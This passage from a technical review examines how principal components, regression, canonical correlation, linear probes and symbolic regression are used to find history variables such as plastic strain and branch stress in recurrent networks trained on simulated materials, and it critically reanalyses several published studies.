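A = np.c_[np.ones(len(Z_fit)), Z_fit]
beta, *_ = np.linalg.lstsq(A, q_fit, rcond=None)
pred = np.c_[np.ones(len(Z_test)), Z_test] @ beta
r2 = 1 - np.sum((q_test - pred)**2) / np.sum((q_test - q_test.mean())**2)
```

On new sequences, $R^2$ can be negative, which means the fit does worse than a constant equal to the function's average. A score can correlate strongly with the function in every test sequence and still give a low $R^2$, because the regression does not adjust the score's sign, scale and offset for each sequence.

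The number of scores can decide the result. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue at the start. The known function here is the network's own output, which is a weighted sum of the units by design. The researchers trained one network with small output weights and another with large ones:

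| | Small output weights | Large output weights |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the output from the first two components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |

The network with large output weights needed eight components to bring $R^2$ above 0.9. Anyone who compared only its two leading scores with the output would wrongly conclude that the state lacks a signal the network is producing. The explained variance would not reveal this mistake, because it is spread over a similar number of components in both networks.

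Schuessler and colleagues explain the difference by writing the output as the product of the size of the output weights, the size of the state, and the correlation between their directions. When the weights are small, the correlation must be high to produce a large enough output, so the output must lie along the leading components. With large weights, a low correlation is enough, and the leading components need not resemble the output. In the network with large weights, the leading components rotated in the same direction for both cues, while the output rotated in opposite directions. Networks that started from different random weights also differed more from one another when their output weights were large. An analysis of the leading components may therefore not apply to another training run.

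### Why the subspace matters more than the single score

Theory often supplies several history variables for a material, but the choice of variables isn't unique. If a model carries two of them forward, replacing them with their sum and difference and rewriting the equations to match gives exactly the same stresses. A network that predicts those stresses therefore need not represent the textbook pair.

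Maia, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency*, describe two earlier works on this freedom. Flaschel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on material data and found that a linear map could recover the reference model's history variables from the learned ones. Raj, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws*, proved when a linear map is the only freedom left.

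Their theorem concerns models built from two functions. The energy $\mathcal{W}$ depends on the strain $\varepsilon$ and a vector of history variables $\xi$, and the dissipation potential $\mathcal{D}$ depends on the rate $\dot\xi$ at which the history variables change. Together they determine the stress and the evolution equation:

$$\sigma = \frac{\partial \mathcal{W}(\varepsilon, \xi)}{\partial \varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{D}(\dot\xi)}{\partial \dot\xi} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{W}(\varepsilon, \xi)}{\partial \xi}, \qquad \xi(0) = 0$$

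One direction is easy to prove. For any invertible matrix $A$, the variables $\eta = A\xi$ give the same stress for every strain history if one replaces the two functions with $\mathcal{W}(\varepsilon, A^{-1}\eta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(A^{-1}\dot\eta)$. The converse starts from two models of this form, with variables $\xi$ and $\eta$, and needs four conditions:

- The two models give the same stress for every strain history.
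- The dissipation potentials are strictly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere, and have their minimum value of zero at a rate of zero.
- A smooth one-to-one map $T$ with a smooth inverse turns one set of variables into the other, so that $\eta = T(\xi)$.
- Within some open range of values and rates, a suitable strain history can bring $\xi$ to any value while it changes at any rate. Maia and colleagues call this a controllability assumption.

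Under these conditions, $T$ must be linear. The proof shows that equal stresses force the two energies to agree up to a constant. The evolution equations then give

$$\mathcal{D}(\dot\xi) = \tilde{\mathcal{D}}\big(\nabla T(\xi)\,\dot\xi\big)$$

for every reachable value and rate, where $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the second model's dissipation potential. The left side does not depend on $\xi$, so the gradient of $T$ can vary with $\xi$ only in ways that leave $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ unchanged. In suitable coordinates these are rotations and reflections, and a smooth map cannot rotate by different amounts in different places without also stretching. The gradient is therefore constant. Since both sets of variables start at zero, there is no offset either.

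The conditions exclude some important cases. Raj and colleagues note that plasticity theories in which loading speed makes no difference are not strictly convex. With a fixed yield stress, the dissipation potential is the yield stress times the size of the plastic strain rate, so its graph is a V with straight sides. The controllability condition can also fail. One of their examples has more history variables than strain components, so the strain cannot produce every possible rate.

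Ordinary LSTMs and GRUs do not have this form, so the theorem does not guarantee that they store a linear map of the textbook variables. A network with a flexible enough update could store the cube of the plastic strain and predict just as well. If the plastic strain were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear regression of the plastic strain on its cube would have an $R^2$ of 0.84, although the cube determines the plastic strain exactly.

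Raj and colleagues also tested the linear relationship in practice. They trained two networks of the required form on the simulated response of polycrystalline magnesium, with different starting weights. Each had six history variables, the number of independent strain components in three dimensions. The history variables of the two networks followed different curves, but a linear map fitted on the training data turned one set into the other with a median error of about 3 per cent on both training and test data. Comparing networks this way is also useful when there is no reference model, because it shows which parts of a representation reappear when a network is retrained.

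An invertible linear map changes the variances of the stored signals and the angles between them, and therefore the principal components, but it does not change the subspace formed by all weighted sums of those signals. When theory determines the history variables only up to a linear map, an analyst should compare subspaces.

Canonical correlation compares two such sets. It finds the weighted sum of the scores and the weighted sum of the known functions that have the highest correlation with each other, then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those already found. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $U_Z^\top U_Q$, where the columns of $U_Z$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the centred scores, and the columns of $U_Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the centred functions. They lie between 0 and 1. With a single function there is only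 one canonical correlation, and its square is the $R^2$ of the regression.

A canonical correlation can be 1 even when the state does not hold every history variable. If the state stores only the sum of two uncorrelated variables of equal variance, the first canonical correlation is 1, but a regression of either variable on the state has an $R^2$ of 0.5. It is therefore better to report all the canonical correlations and a separate regression for each history variable. Fitting weights to both the scores and the functions also makes overfitting easier. Once the number of scores plus the number of functions exceeds the number of time steps minus one, at least one canonical correlation is exactly 1 whatever the data. As with regression, the analyst should fit the weights on some sequences and calculate the correlations on others.

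### Other ways to choose directions

Principal component analysis chooses directions by variance alone. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose projections are statistically independent, a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. It usually rescales the principal component scores to equal variance and then rotates them until they are as independent as possible. In the 60-degree example, the rescaled scores are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, so a rotation of 45 degrees recovers $a$ and $b$.

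Independent component analysis only works if the underlying signals are independent and at most one of them has a normal distribution. History variables are often not independent, because the same loading drives them all. Plastic strain and accumulated plastic strain, for instance, change at exactly the same moments. The order and scale of the recovered signals are also arbitrary.

Demixed principal component analysis uses what the experimenter knows about each run. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, developed it for recordings from animals performing tasks. In the simplest case, the method splits the recording $X$, with one row per neuron, into a part $X_t$ that varies only with time and a part $X_s$ that varies with the stimulus. It then minimises

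$$\|X_s - F_s D_s X\|^2 + \|X_t - F_t D_t X\|^2$$

Each matrix $D$ compresses the full recording into a few scores, and each matrix $F$ expands those scores to reproduce only its own part of the recording. The directions in $D$ need not be perpendicular, so the method can separate signals that ordinary principal components would mix.

In recordings of 832 neurons from two monkeys that compared vibrations three seconds apart, about 90 per cent of the signal variance depended only on time. Ordinary principal components mixed the effects of time, the stimulus and the monkey's decision. Demixed components separated these effects and explained almost as much total variance.

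This method needs a balanced set of runs, such as every combination of several load sizes and several directions over the same period. For a recurrent network, the analyst can produce such a set by choosing the inputs. A ramp common to all runs then has its own components and no longer obscures the others. The method separates the influences of the experimental settings but does not look for a particular history variable, so the analyst must still compare the resulting scores with the known functions.

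A linear probe goes straight to the known function. It is a regression of the function on all the units of the state, with no principal components in between, and the fitted weights form a linear readout. To reduce overfitting, analysts often add a penalty on large weights and minimise

$$\|q - \bar X w\|^2 + \alpha \|w\|^2$$

where $q$ is the centred function, $\bar X$ the centred matrix of states and $w$ the vector of weights. The penalty multiplies the regression weight of each principal component by $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\alpha)$, where $s_j$ is its singular value. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the factors are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. Keeping only the first two components would make them 1, 1 and 0, so the penalty reduces the influence of minor components without discarding them.

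A linear probe is the most direct test of whether a known function can be decoded linearly from the state. Its success does not show that the function dominates the memory, because the probe can use directions along which the state hardly varies. A probe can also recover a function that the network never learned, especially one that is easy to compute from the recent inputs.

### Finding a formula without a candidate

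An analyst who has no candidate function from theory can use symbolic regression to search for a formula that describes the recorded states. This method builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication, and looks for one that is short and accurate.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. For each task, the method searches for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect accuracy, then simplifies that network's weights. If the network's update is $h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b$, then replacing the state $h_t$ with $Ah_t$ and the matrix $W$ with $AWA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every output the same as long as the other weights are changed to match. History variables have the same linear freedom, which the method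 uses to make $W$ as close to diagonal as possible.

One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering whether to carry a 1. About 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. The carry is the history variable here, and the method found it without being given a candidate. It tried all 24 ways of assigning pairs of bits to the four clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program, which was the standard algorithm for binary addition.

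For whole numbers, the method looks for a regular grid in the hidden states. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5 with a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2. Once every state has an integer label, the network's update can be written as a table, and the program searches for a formula that reproduces the table exactly.

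The method produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed the tasks that their networks failed to learn, so the networks had learned the other 30 tasks but the method failed to extract accurate programs from them. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), describes two main causes. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity blurred the grid, and sometimes the network computed with continuous values, which a finite table cannot represent. The second limitation matters for materials, whose history variables are usually continuous.

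The journal version also reports that networks tended to store $n$ integers linearly in $n$ dimensions, but the directions were not perpendicular, as in the 60-degree example. A linear probe therefore suits these networks better than plain principal components.

If a network's state is continuous, one can look for an equation that describes how it changes over time. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) writes the change in the state as a weighted sum of simple terms, such as powers and products, with most of the weights set to zero. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* (2025) applies SINDy to the state of a GRU. It argues that fitting such an equation to an ordinary GRU after training is unlikely to work, so it trains the network and the equation together and penalises disagreement between them. *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos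 to climate* (2026) uses the same scheme, with an equation that predicts the state one time step ahead. Joint training can give a compact model of the data, but it is weak evidence about what a network stores when it is not trained to follow a simple equation.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also redesigned the network to make extraction easier. In *Weights to Code*, they built a transformer, which looks back at earlier inputs instead of carrying a recurrent state. Training gradually pushes its internal choices to become discrete, and symbolic regression then recovers the arithmetic in each small part. This method performed about as well as that of Michaud and colleagues on the discrete tasks both can handle, and it also works on tasks with continuous intermediate values.

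A formula that fits well may still be the wrong one. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies symbolic regression to a network that had learned a differential equation from noisy data. It marks the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity separately from the one that most resembles the true equation. In one search, the formula with the best balance had almost three times the error of another that was twice as complex, so the choice between them depended on how heavily the search penalised complexity. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) treats the formula as a simplified approximation of the trained network, not as proof that the network itself is interpretable. It then simulates the recovered equations forward in time, where small errors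 in a formula can accumulate and become visible.

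## Two published cases: plastic strain and viscoelastic relaxation

Koeppe and colleagues report two resemblances in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics*, one to plastic strain and the other to an exponential function. Both have simpler explanations than the ones they give, and the published equations are enough to work these out.

### Data, search and training

Koeppe and colleagues simulated three materials, each with a single strain and a single stress. One was rubber-like, and its stress depended only on the present stretch. A feedforward network was enough to model it, and because such a network carries no state from step to step, there was no memory to analyse. The other two materials, one plastic and one viscoelastic, needed recurrent networks.

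For each material, the researchers generated 10,000 sequences of 10,000 time steps and randomly assigned 70 per cent to training, 15 per cent to validation (choosing between networks and detecting overfitting) and 15 per cent to testing. Each sequence has five phases of loading and unloading. They drew control values for the load from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and connected them with ramps. For the plastic material, the ramps' shapes varied randomly among linear, quadratic, square-root, exponential, sine and half-sine. The viscoelastic sequences consist of linear ramps and holds, during which the stress stays constant.

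They chose the design of each network with Hyperband, a search procedure that trains many random designs briefly, discards the worst and keeps training the rest. The designs could have two to six layers, 4 to 128 units per layer in steps of four, and one of four types of recurrent unit. With five learning rates and three batch sizes, this makes 9,600 combinations. By the algorithm's formulas, Hyperband would try only 82 of these with their settings, and 51 of the 82 would get about one pass through the training data before the first cut. They then trained the best design for 301 passes. They call the result of such a search a "natural" choice for the problem, but a second search could have returned a different network with different components.

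| | Plastic material | Viscoelastic material |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Strain | Stress |
| Outputs | Stress, plastic strain | Strain, branch stress |
| Recurrent layers | 4 LSTM layers of 52 units | 3 GRU layers of 120 units |
| Units analysed | 208 | 360 |
| Mean squared error, training | 5.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean squared error, validation | 5.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean squared error, test | 4.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
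| Square root of the test error | 0.0066 | 0.0011 |
| First component resembles | Plastic strain, sign reversed | A "modified exponential function" |

Both networks are accurate. The typical error of the plastic network is about 1 per cent of the yield stress. The researchers also write that their errors approach the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 10⁻⁷ for numbers near 1, but this compares a squared error with an unsquared one. The viscoelastic network's typical error of 0.0011 is about 9,000 times larger than that precision. (Their discussion also gives the lowest test error as 2.45 × 10⁻⁶, which disagrees with the 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ in their results.)

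They analysed each memory on one random test sequence and judged by eye how closely the component scores resembled the history variable. They report no correlation, regression or explained variance.

### The plastic material

The simulated metal has the same stiffness ($E = 1$) and fixed yield stress ($\sigma_Y = 0.6$) as the metal in the earlier example. Its equations are

$$\sigma = E(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^P), \qquad |\sigma| \le \sigma_Y, \qquad \dot\varepsilon^P = \gamma\,\operatorname{sign}(\sigma)$$

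where the rate $\gamma$ is zero while the stress is below the limit and can be positive only at the limit. (The journal version prints the yield condition as $f_y = 1$, but with its definition of $f_y$, which here reduces to $|\sigma| - \sigma_Y$, yielding happens at $f_y = 0$.)

A simulation of this material has to remember only one number. At each step it computes a trial stress, assuming that the plastic strain has not changed:

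$$\sigma^* = E(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon^P_{t-1})$$

If the trial stress is within the limit, the plastic strain keeps its old value. Otherwise the plastic strain moves just far enough to bring the stress back to the limit:

$$\varepsilon^P_t = \varepsilon_t - \operatorname{sign}(\sigma^*)\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{E}$$

The LSTM network could store the equivalent of this one number in 208 cell-state entries. Koeppe and colleagues report that the first principal component of those entries followed the plastic strain with its sign reversed, "without being trained directly", and that the second and third components did not contribute. They conclude that the network learned history variables equivalent to the plastic strain.

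### The viscoelastic material

The second material behaves like two mechanisms side by side. One is a spring of stiffness $E$. The other, called the branch, is a spring of stiffness $E_1$ in line with a dashpot, a piston in thick fluid that resists in proportion to its speed. Both mechanisms undergo the same strain, and their stresses add up:

$$\sigma = E\varepsilon + \sigma_1, \qquad \dot\sigma_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\tau_1} = E_1\dot\varepsilon$$

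The history variable is the branch stress $\sigma_1$, which decays exponentially with the time constant $\tau_1$ if the strain stays constant. The researchers set $E = 1$, $E_1 = 0.5$ and $\tau_1 = 0.1667$. They prescribed the stress, so their material creeps, meaning that its strain continues to grow for a while under a constant stress.

The paper describes the first component of the GRU network as looking like a modified exponential rather than the branch stress. Later layers can, on this account, shift and scale the exponential to produce the answer. The paper's interpretation is that the network ignored the history variable that generated the training data and found something closer to the exact textbook solution. It calls this result remarkable and suggests that the same method could uncover unknown formulas in experimental data. It does not say how the exponential was modified or what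 its decay time was.

### The history variables were training targets

The calculations from here on do not appear in the article, but they follow from its equations and parameter values.

Plastic strain was one of the plastic network's outputs, so the network had to make it readable from its last hidden state. The viscoelastic network likewise learned to output the branch stress. The training error averages over the two outputs, so half of its terms measure how well the plastic network reproduces plastic strain. The phrase "without being trained directly" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the cell states themselves had no training target.

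A fairer test is to train a network to predict only stress. Barreira, Soydan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity*, using a recurrent model with a linear state update. They trained it on pairs of strain and stress from simulated copper, without prescribing any history variables. One of its eight state variables had an average correlation of −0.91 with the equivalent plastic strain, a measure of accumulated plastic deformation. A match can therefore arise even when the network is not trained to predict the history variable. However, the same state variable had a correlation of −0.86 with the equivalent stress, so the match is not very specific. The equivalent plastic strain also never decreases, which makes it easier to match by chance.

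Guevara Garban and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained their LSTM on stress alone. Two components explained about 88 per cent of the variance of its hidden state, but most units did not behave like classical history variables, which they describe as growing during plastic deformation and staying constant during elastic deformation. They suggest that the units hold a mixture of stress and variables that track the plastic process. The behaviour of single units is weak evidence against a match, because the network can spread a variable across many units. Their description of history variables also fits accumulated plastic strain better than plastic strain itself, which can decrease when the load reverses.

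### Each history variable is a difference between input and output

The plastic strain equals $\varepsilon - \sigma/E$. Rearranging the viscoelastic stress equation gives a similar expression for the branch stress, $\sigma_1 = \sigma - E\varepsilon$.

With $E = 1$, the two outputs of each network add up to its input. In the plastic network, stress plus plastic strain equals the input strain. In the viscoelastic network, strain plus branch stress equals the input stress. The second output can therefore be calculated from the input and the first output.

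We should therefore expect to find the history variable in the memory even if it were removed from the training targets. In any network that predicts stress accurately through a linear output layer, the plastic strain can be computed as a weighted sum of the last hidden state and the current strain. Accurate stress prediction does require memory, but the test error already measures that accuracy. Finding plastic strain in the state adds evidence only if it appears in a form that accurate prediction doesn't require, for example as the dominant direction of the cell state.

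### How much plastic strain resembles the input

The stress cannot exceed 0.6 in either direction, so with a stiffness of 1 the plastic strain cannot differ from the strain by more than 0.6. Mathematicians call this relationship the play operator, after the slack in a loose mechanical joint. *A new phase field model for material fatigue in oscillating elastoplastic beam* (2013) splits the strain of such a material into a bounded part, which gives the stress, and a remainder, which is the play operator's output. *Hysteresis and controllability of affine driftless systems* (2020) explains that the output can lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the input, and that its position in that range depends on the past.

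The following path starts with fresh metal:

| Strain | Plastic strain | Stress | What happens on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Elastic stretching up to the limit |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yielding |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Elastic unloading |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Elastic compression up to the limit |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | Yielding in compression |

After yielding in tension, the metal does not yield in compression until the strain has fallen by 1.2. The plastic strain stays constant during that fall, whereas a component score that copied the input would keep changing.

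Whether this difference is visible depends on how far the strain travels. If the strain follows the path in the table at constant speed, its correlation with the plastic strain is only 0.09, and a copy of the input would look nothing like plastic strain. Larger strains make the two harder to tell apart. For a strain that ramps linearly back and forth between $-A$ and $A$, with $A$ greater than 0.6, the correlation settles at

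$$r = \left(1 - \frac{0.6}{A}\right)\sqrt{1 + \frac{1.2}{A}}$$

| Range of the strain | Correlation between strain and plastic strain |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.0 | 0.59 |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.71 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.80 |
| −2.0 to 2.0 | 0.89 |
| −3.0 to 3.0 | 0.95 |

Five values drawn from the distribution that Koeppe and colleagues used span 2.3 on average, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Their sequences are not regular cycles, so the table is only a guide. It suggests that a score that merely copied the input would resemble plastic strain moderately in a typical sequence and strongly in one with large strains. A memory cell can copy its input without retaining anything from earlier steps, by clearing its old content at every step and admitting the new input.

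The flat stretches after each reversal are therefore the most informative part of the comparison. If the first component stays constant there, it is not a copy of the strain. The researchers plotted the strain, the plastic strain and the components for the same sequence, so a reader can look for these stretches. However, they do not mention the stretches in their text or consider the input as an alternative explanation.

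The same calculation may help explain why plastic strain was the first component. In the settled cycle, stress and plastic strain are uncorrelated, so the variance of the strain is the sum of their variances. Plastic strain contributes more of that variance once the strain ranges beyond ±1.2. In that case, if a network simply stored its two outputs equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, plastic strain would be the first principal component and stress the second.

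### The branch stress is already exponential

The contrast that the researchers draw for the viscoelastic material, between the history variable and an exponential, largely disappears when the prescribed quantity is the stress. Substituting $\varepsilon = (\sigma - \sigma_1)/E$ into the equation for the branch gives

$$\dot\sigma_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\tau_c} = \frac{E_1}{E + E_1}\,\dot\sigma, \qquad \tau_c = \tau_1\,\frac{E + E_1}{E} = 0.25$$

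If the stress changes at a constant rate $s$, the solution is a constant plus an exponential:

$$\sigma_1(t) = \frac{s}{12} + \left(\sigma_1(0) - \frac{s}{12}\right)e^{-t/0.25}$$

During a hold, $s = 0$ and the branch stress decays. The viscoelastic sequences consist of linear ramps and holds, so the branch stress is a shifted and scaled exponential in every phase. Describing a component as exponential therefore cannot distinguish it from the history variable.

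The exact solution to which the researchers compare the network contains the same curve. When a stress of 1 is applied suddenly and then held, the strain is

$$C(t) = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - e^{-t/0.25}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}e^{-t/0.25}$$

The branch stress in this test is $\tfrac{1}{3}e^{-t/0.25}$, and the exact solution is 1 minus this stress. Because the scale, offset and sign of a component score are arbitrary, the two curves are equivalent candidates during a hold.

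The researchers also contrast the network's exponential with the numerical integration that produced the training data. With 10,000 steps over a time of 1, each step is 0.0001 long. During a hold, the integration divides the branch stress by 1.0004 at each step. After one time constant, or 2,500 steps, the result differs from the exact exponential by 0.02 per cent. Branch stresses are below 1, so the difference is less than 0.0001. The network's typical error is 0.0011, so a plot could not show which of the two curves it had learned.

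Short phases make identification even harder. If the five phases are equally long, each lasts 0.2, or 0.8 time constants. Over that period an exponential falls only to 45 per cent of its starting value and, as shown earlier, is hard to tell from a straight line. A curve that bends slightly in each phase could be this exponential, one with a different time constant, or something else. Estimating the time constant from the component and comparing it with the expected value of 0.25 would be a much more precise test than looking at the general shape.

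### The strain as another candidate

The component may also have followed the strain, which is the network's main output. Suppose the stress rises from 0 to 1, holds, returns to 0 and holds again, with each phase lasting 0.2:

| Time | Stress | Branch stress | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

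During each hold, the strain is a constant minus the branch stress, so it follows the same exponential upside down. During the ramps, it is a straight line plus an exponential, which also fits the description "modified exponential". The strain varies much more than the branch stress, so if a network stored both equally strongly, its first component would tend to resemble the strain. Koeppe and colleagues compared the components with the branch stress and did not discuss the strain as an alternative.

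The table also casts doubt on the paper's statement that the second and third components do not contribute. The final layer computes both outputs as weighted sums of the last GRU layer's hidden state. If that state varied along only one direction, both outputs would be straight-line functions of the same score, and therefore of each other. But strain and branch stress rise together in the first phase and move in opposite directions in the second, so at least one component after the first must contribute to the outputs, however little variance it explains. The argument is weaker for the LSTM, because the analysis used its cell state, and the output gate can add variation before the final layer.

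The plots cannot easily support the statement either, because the rescaling the researchers describe would keep the second and third curves from looking flat. Either they scaled the scores differently, or they judged the contributions by something other than the height of the curves.

Barreira and colleagues found a more plausible number of components. The state of their network for copper had appreciable variance in seven directions, and the number stayed at seven when they enlarged the state. The reference model also has seven state variables: six components of stress and the equivalent plastic strain. The network therefore seems to store stress and a measure of plastic deformation.

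### What remains of the two findings

For the plastic material, the remaining finding is that a curve resembling plastic strain dominated the cell states of one network during one sequence, which training did not guarantee. The result would be stronger if the first component stayed constant after each reversal in sequences with small strains, where a copy of the input looks quite different. Even then, it would describe how the network stores information, not whether it uses that component to compute the stress.

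The viscoelastic finding is weaker. The memory apparently contains a signal that relaxes, which the network needs to predict creep. This signal resembles an exact solution, but the solution and the history variable contain the same exponential, so the resemblance does not show that the network encodes the solution rather than the variable. The finding therefore gives little support to the proposal that this method could discover unknown formulas for new materials.

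Koeppe and colleagues also conclude that they can rule out Clever Hans predictors. They take the term from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The classifier relied mainly on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened its decision, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The output of a second network, trained on the same task, barely changed when the researchers removed the tag.

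Lapuschkin and colleagues identified a specific cue and changed it to see whether the answer changed too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts a similar test in which the horse Clever Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Koeppe and colleagues neither name a possible cue nor change one. Their test sequences come from the same generator as the training sequences, so any regularity that helps in training also helps in testing.

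The network is less likely to use an obvious shortcut here than with photographs, because it receives a single number at each step and past strain determines the correct stress exactly. To reach an error of 0.0066 on 1,500 new sequences, it must track something closely related to the plastic strain. It could still depend on features that all the sequences share, such as their length, the number of phases or the typical size of a time step. A network that depended on these features could have the same leading component.

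Barreira and colleagues found a serious dependence of this kind in an earlier type of recurrent network for plasticity, whose state variables, they note, Bonatti and Mohr had shown to be interpretable. After training on strain paths of 500 steps, the network had a mean squared error of 6 × 10⁻⁶ on test paths that also had 500 steps. On the same test paths described in 125 steps, the error rose to 2 × 10⁻², more than 3,000 times higher. The stress in such a metal should not depend on how finely one divides the path. The network had therefore learned a dependence on step size that the material does not have, even though this type of network has interpretable state variables.

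The viscoelastic and plastic networks might pass such a test. But a visual match on one sequence cannot replace it, so the claim that Clever Hans behaviour can be ruled out lacks support.

### Rerunning the analysis

Readers can check most of these points, because the researchers published their material on Zenodo, an open repository, as *Dataset: Explainable artificial intelligence for mechanics* (Koeppe, Bamer and colleagues, 2021). According to the journal article, the deposit includes the simulated data and the trained networks, with different designs saved at different stages of training. A useful reanalysis would take four steps:

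1. Compute the components from many test sequences together and report the explained variance of each.

2. For the plastic network, compare the leading scores with the strain, the stress and the plastic strain, using one sign for all sequences. Report sequences with small and large strain ranges separately, since only the former clearly distinguish plastic strain from the input.

3. For the viscoelastic network, fit each leading score with a weighted sum of the stress and the branch stress. The strain is the difference between these two, so the fit covers it as well. An $R^2$ near 1 on new sequences would mean that the "modified exponential" is a mixture of textbook quantities.

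4. Repeat the comparison for the other saved designs and for earlier stages of training. A match that appears in only one design says little about how networks in general represent the material, and one that is already present before the error falls probably owes little to training.

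## Later applications to materials and river basins

Researchers have since looked for known quantities in networks trained on other simulated metals and polymers, and hydrologists have done the same with networks that predict river flow. The conclusions in several of these papers are stronger than their figures support, but most include enough detail for a reader to see which claims go too far.

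### Closed loops in a plasticity network

Besides the polymer network described earlier, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah trained a 64-unit LSTM on a simulated metal under cyclic loading. As the metal deforms, its elastic range shifts, and a history variable called the backstress, $\alpha$, marks the centre of the range. The network predicted the stress with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Its hidden states, projected onto two principal components, formed closed loops with separate branches for loading and unloading. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah interpret the gap between the branches as a sign of the backstress and conclude that the network had learned to store the loading history.

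A repeating input is enough to produce closed loops. If the strain cycles with a fixed period and the network settles into the same period, its state returns to the same point after every cycle and traces a closed curve in any projection.

A unit needs very little memory to produce the gap between the branches. Suppose it keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step and adds 1 per cent of the current strain, and the strain is a sine wave of height 1 with 1,000 steps per cycle, about as many as in this dataset. The unit then lags 88 steps behind the strain. Its value is −0.45 when the strain rises through zero and +0.45 when the strain falls through zero, so a plot of the unit against the strain is a wide ellipse, even though the unit has no yield stress or backstress. Plastic strain would trace a loop with flat sides, because it stays constant after each reversal, but the paper does not compare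 the loops with plastic strain or backstress.

A more serious problem is that the network may have received the previous step's plastic strain as an input, in which case it would hardly need a memory. The paper's formula for the network lists the current strain as the only external input, but its plots of input importance also include plastic strain, which one plot labels as the value from the previous step. In the paper's equations, the stress is again the stiffness times the difference between strain and plastic strain. Plastic strain changes only while the stress differs from the backstress by more than the yield stress, at a rate proportional to the excess. The backstress changes $C$ times as fast as the plastic strain, where $C$ is a material constant, so if both start at zero, the backstress is $\alpha = C\varepsilon^P$. The previous plastic strain therefore determines the previous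 backstress, and together with the current strain it determines the new stress. For a given metal and time step, a feedforward network could do the whole calculation. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah varied the material constants between sequences, so a memory could still help to estimate them, but this is not the memory they describe.

The two inputs also form a loop, because plastic strain lags behind strain during a cycle, so a hidden state that only copied them would show the same two branches.

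In one of the importance plots, SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, assigns 68 per cent of the influence to plastic strain and 32 per cent to strain. This shows that the network relies on a history variable that has to be calculated outside the network and supplied at every step, although the paper treats the result as confirmation that the network has captured the material's memory.

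### A claimed hierarchy of memory

For the polymer, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah claim that the three GRU layers form a hierarchy, from an immediate elastic response to long-term memory. Their evidence includes the variance shares discussed earlier and a slope for each layer, which describes how steeply the strength of its fluctuations changes with frequency.

| Layer | First component's share, in the text | The same share, in the summary table | Slope | The paper's interpretation of the slope |
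|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.76 | −11.93 | Fast decay |
| 2 | 81.1% | 0.41 | −12.09 | Moderate relaxation |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.63 | −11.89 | Slow decay |

Both sets of shares are lowest in the middle layer, so neither progresses steadily from layer to layer, and the slopes don't either. According to the paper, a more negative slope means faster loss of information, so the middle layer would lose it fastest. But the slopes differ by less than 2 per cent, and the paper gives no uncertainties or results from repeated training to show whether this difference matters.

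The mean power of the fluctuations does rise through the layers, from 0.25 to 0.68 to 1.67. But power normally grows with the square of the amplitude, so the increase could simply mean that units in the third layer fluctuate 2.6 times as strongly as those in the first.

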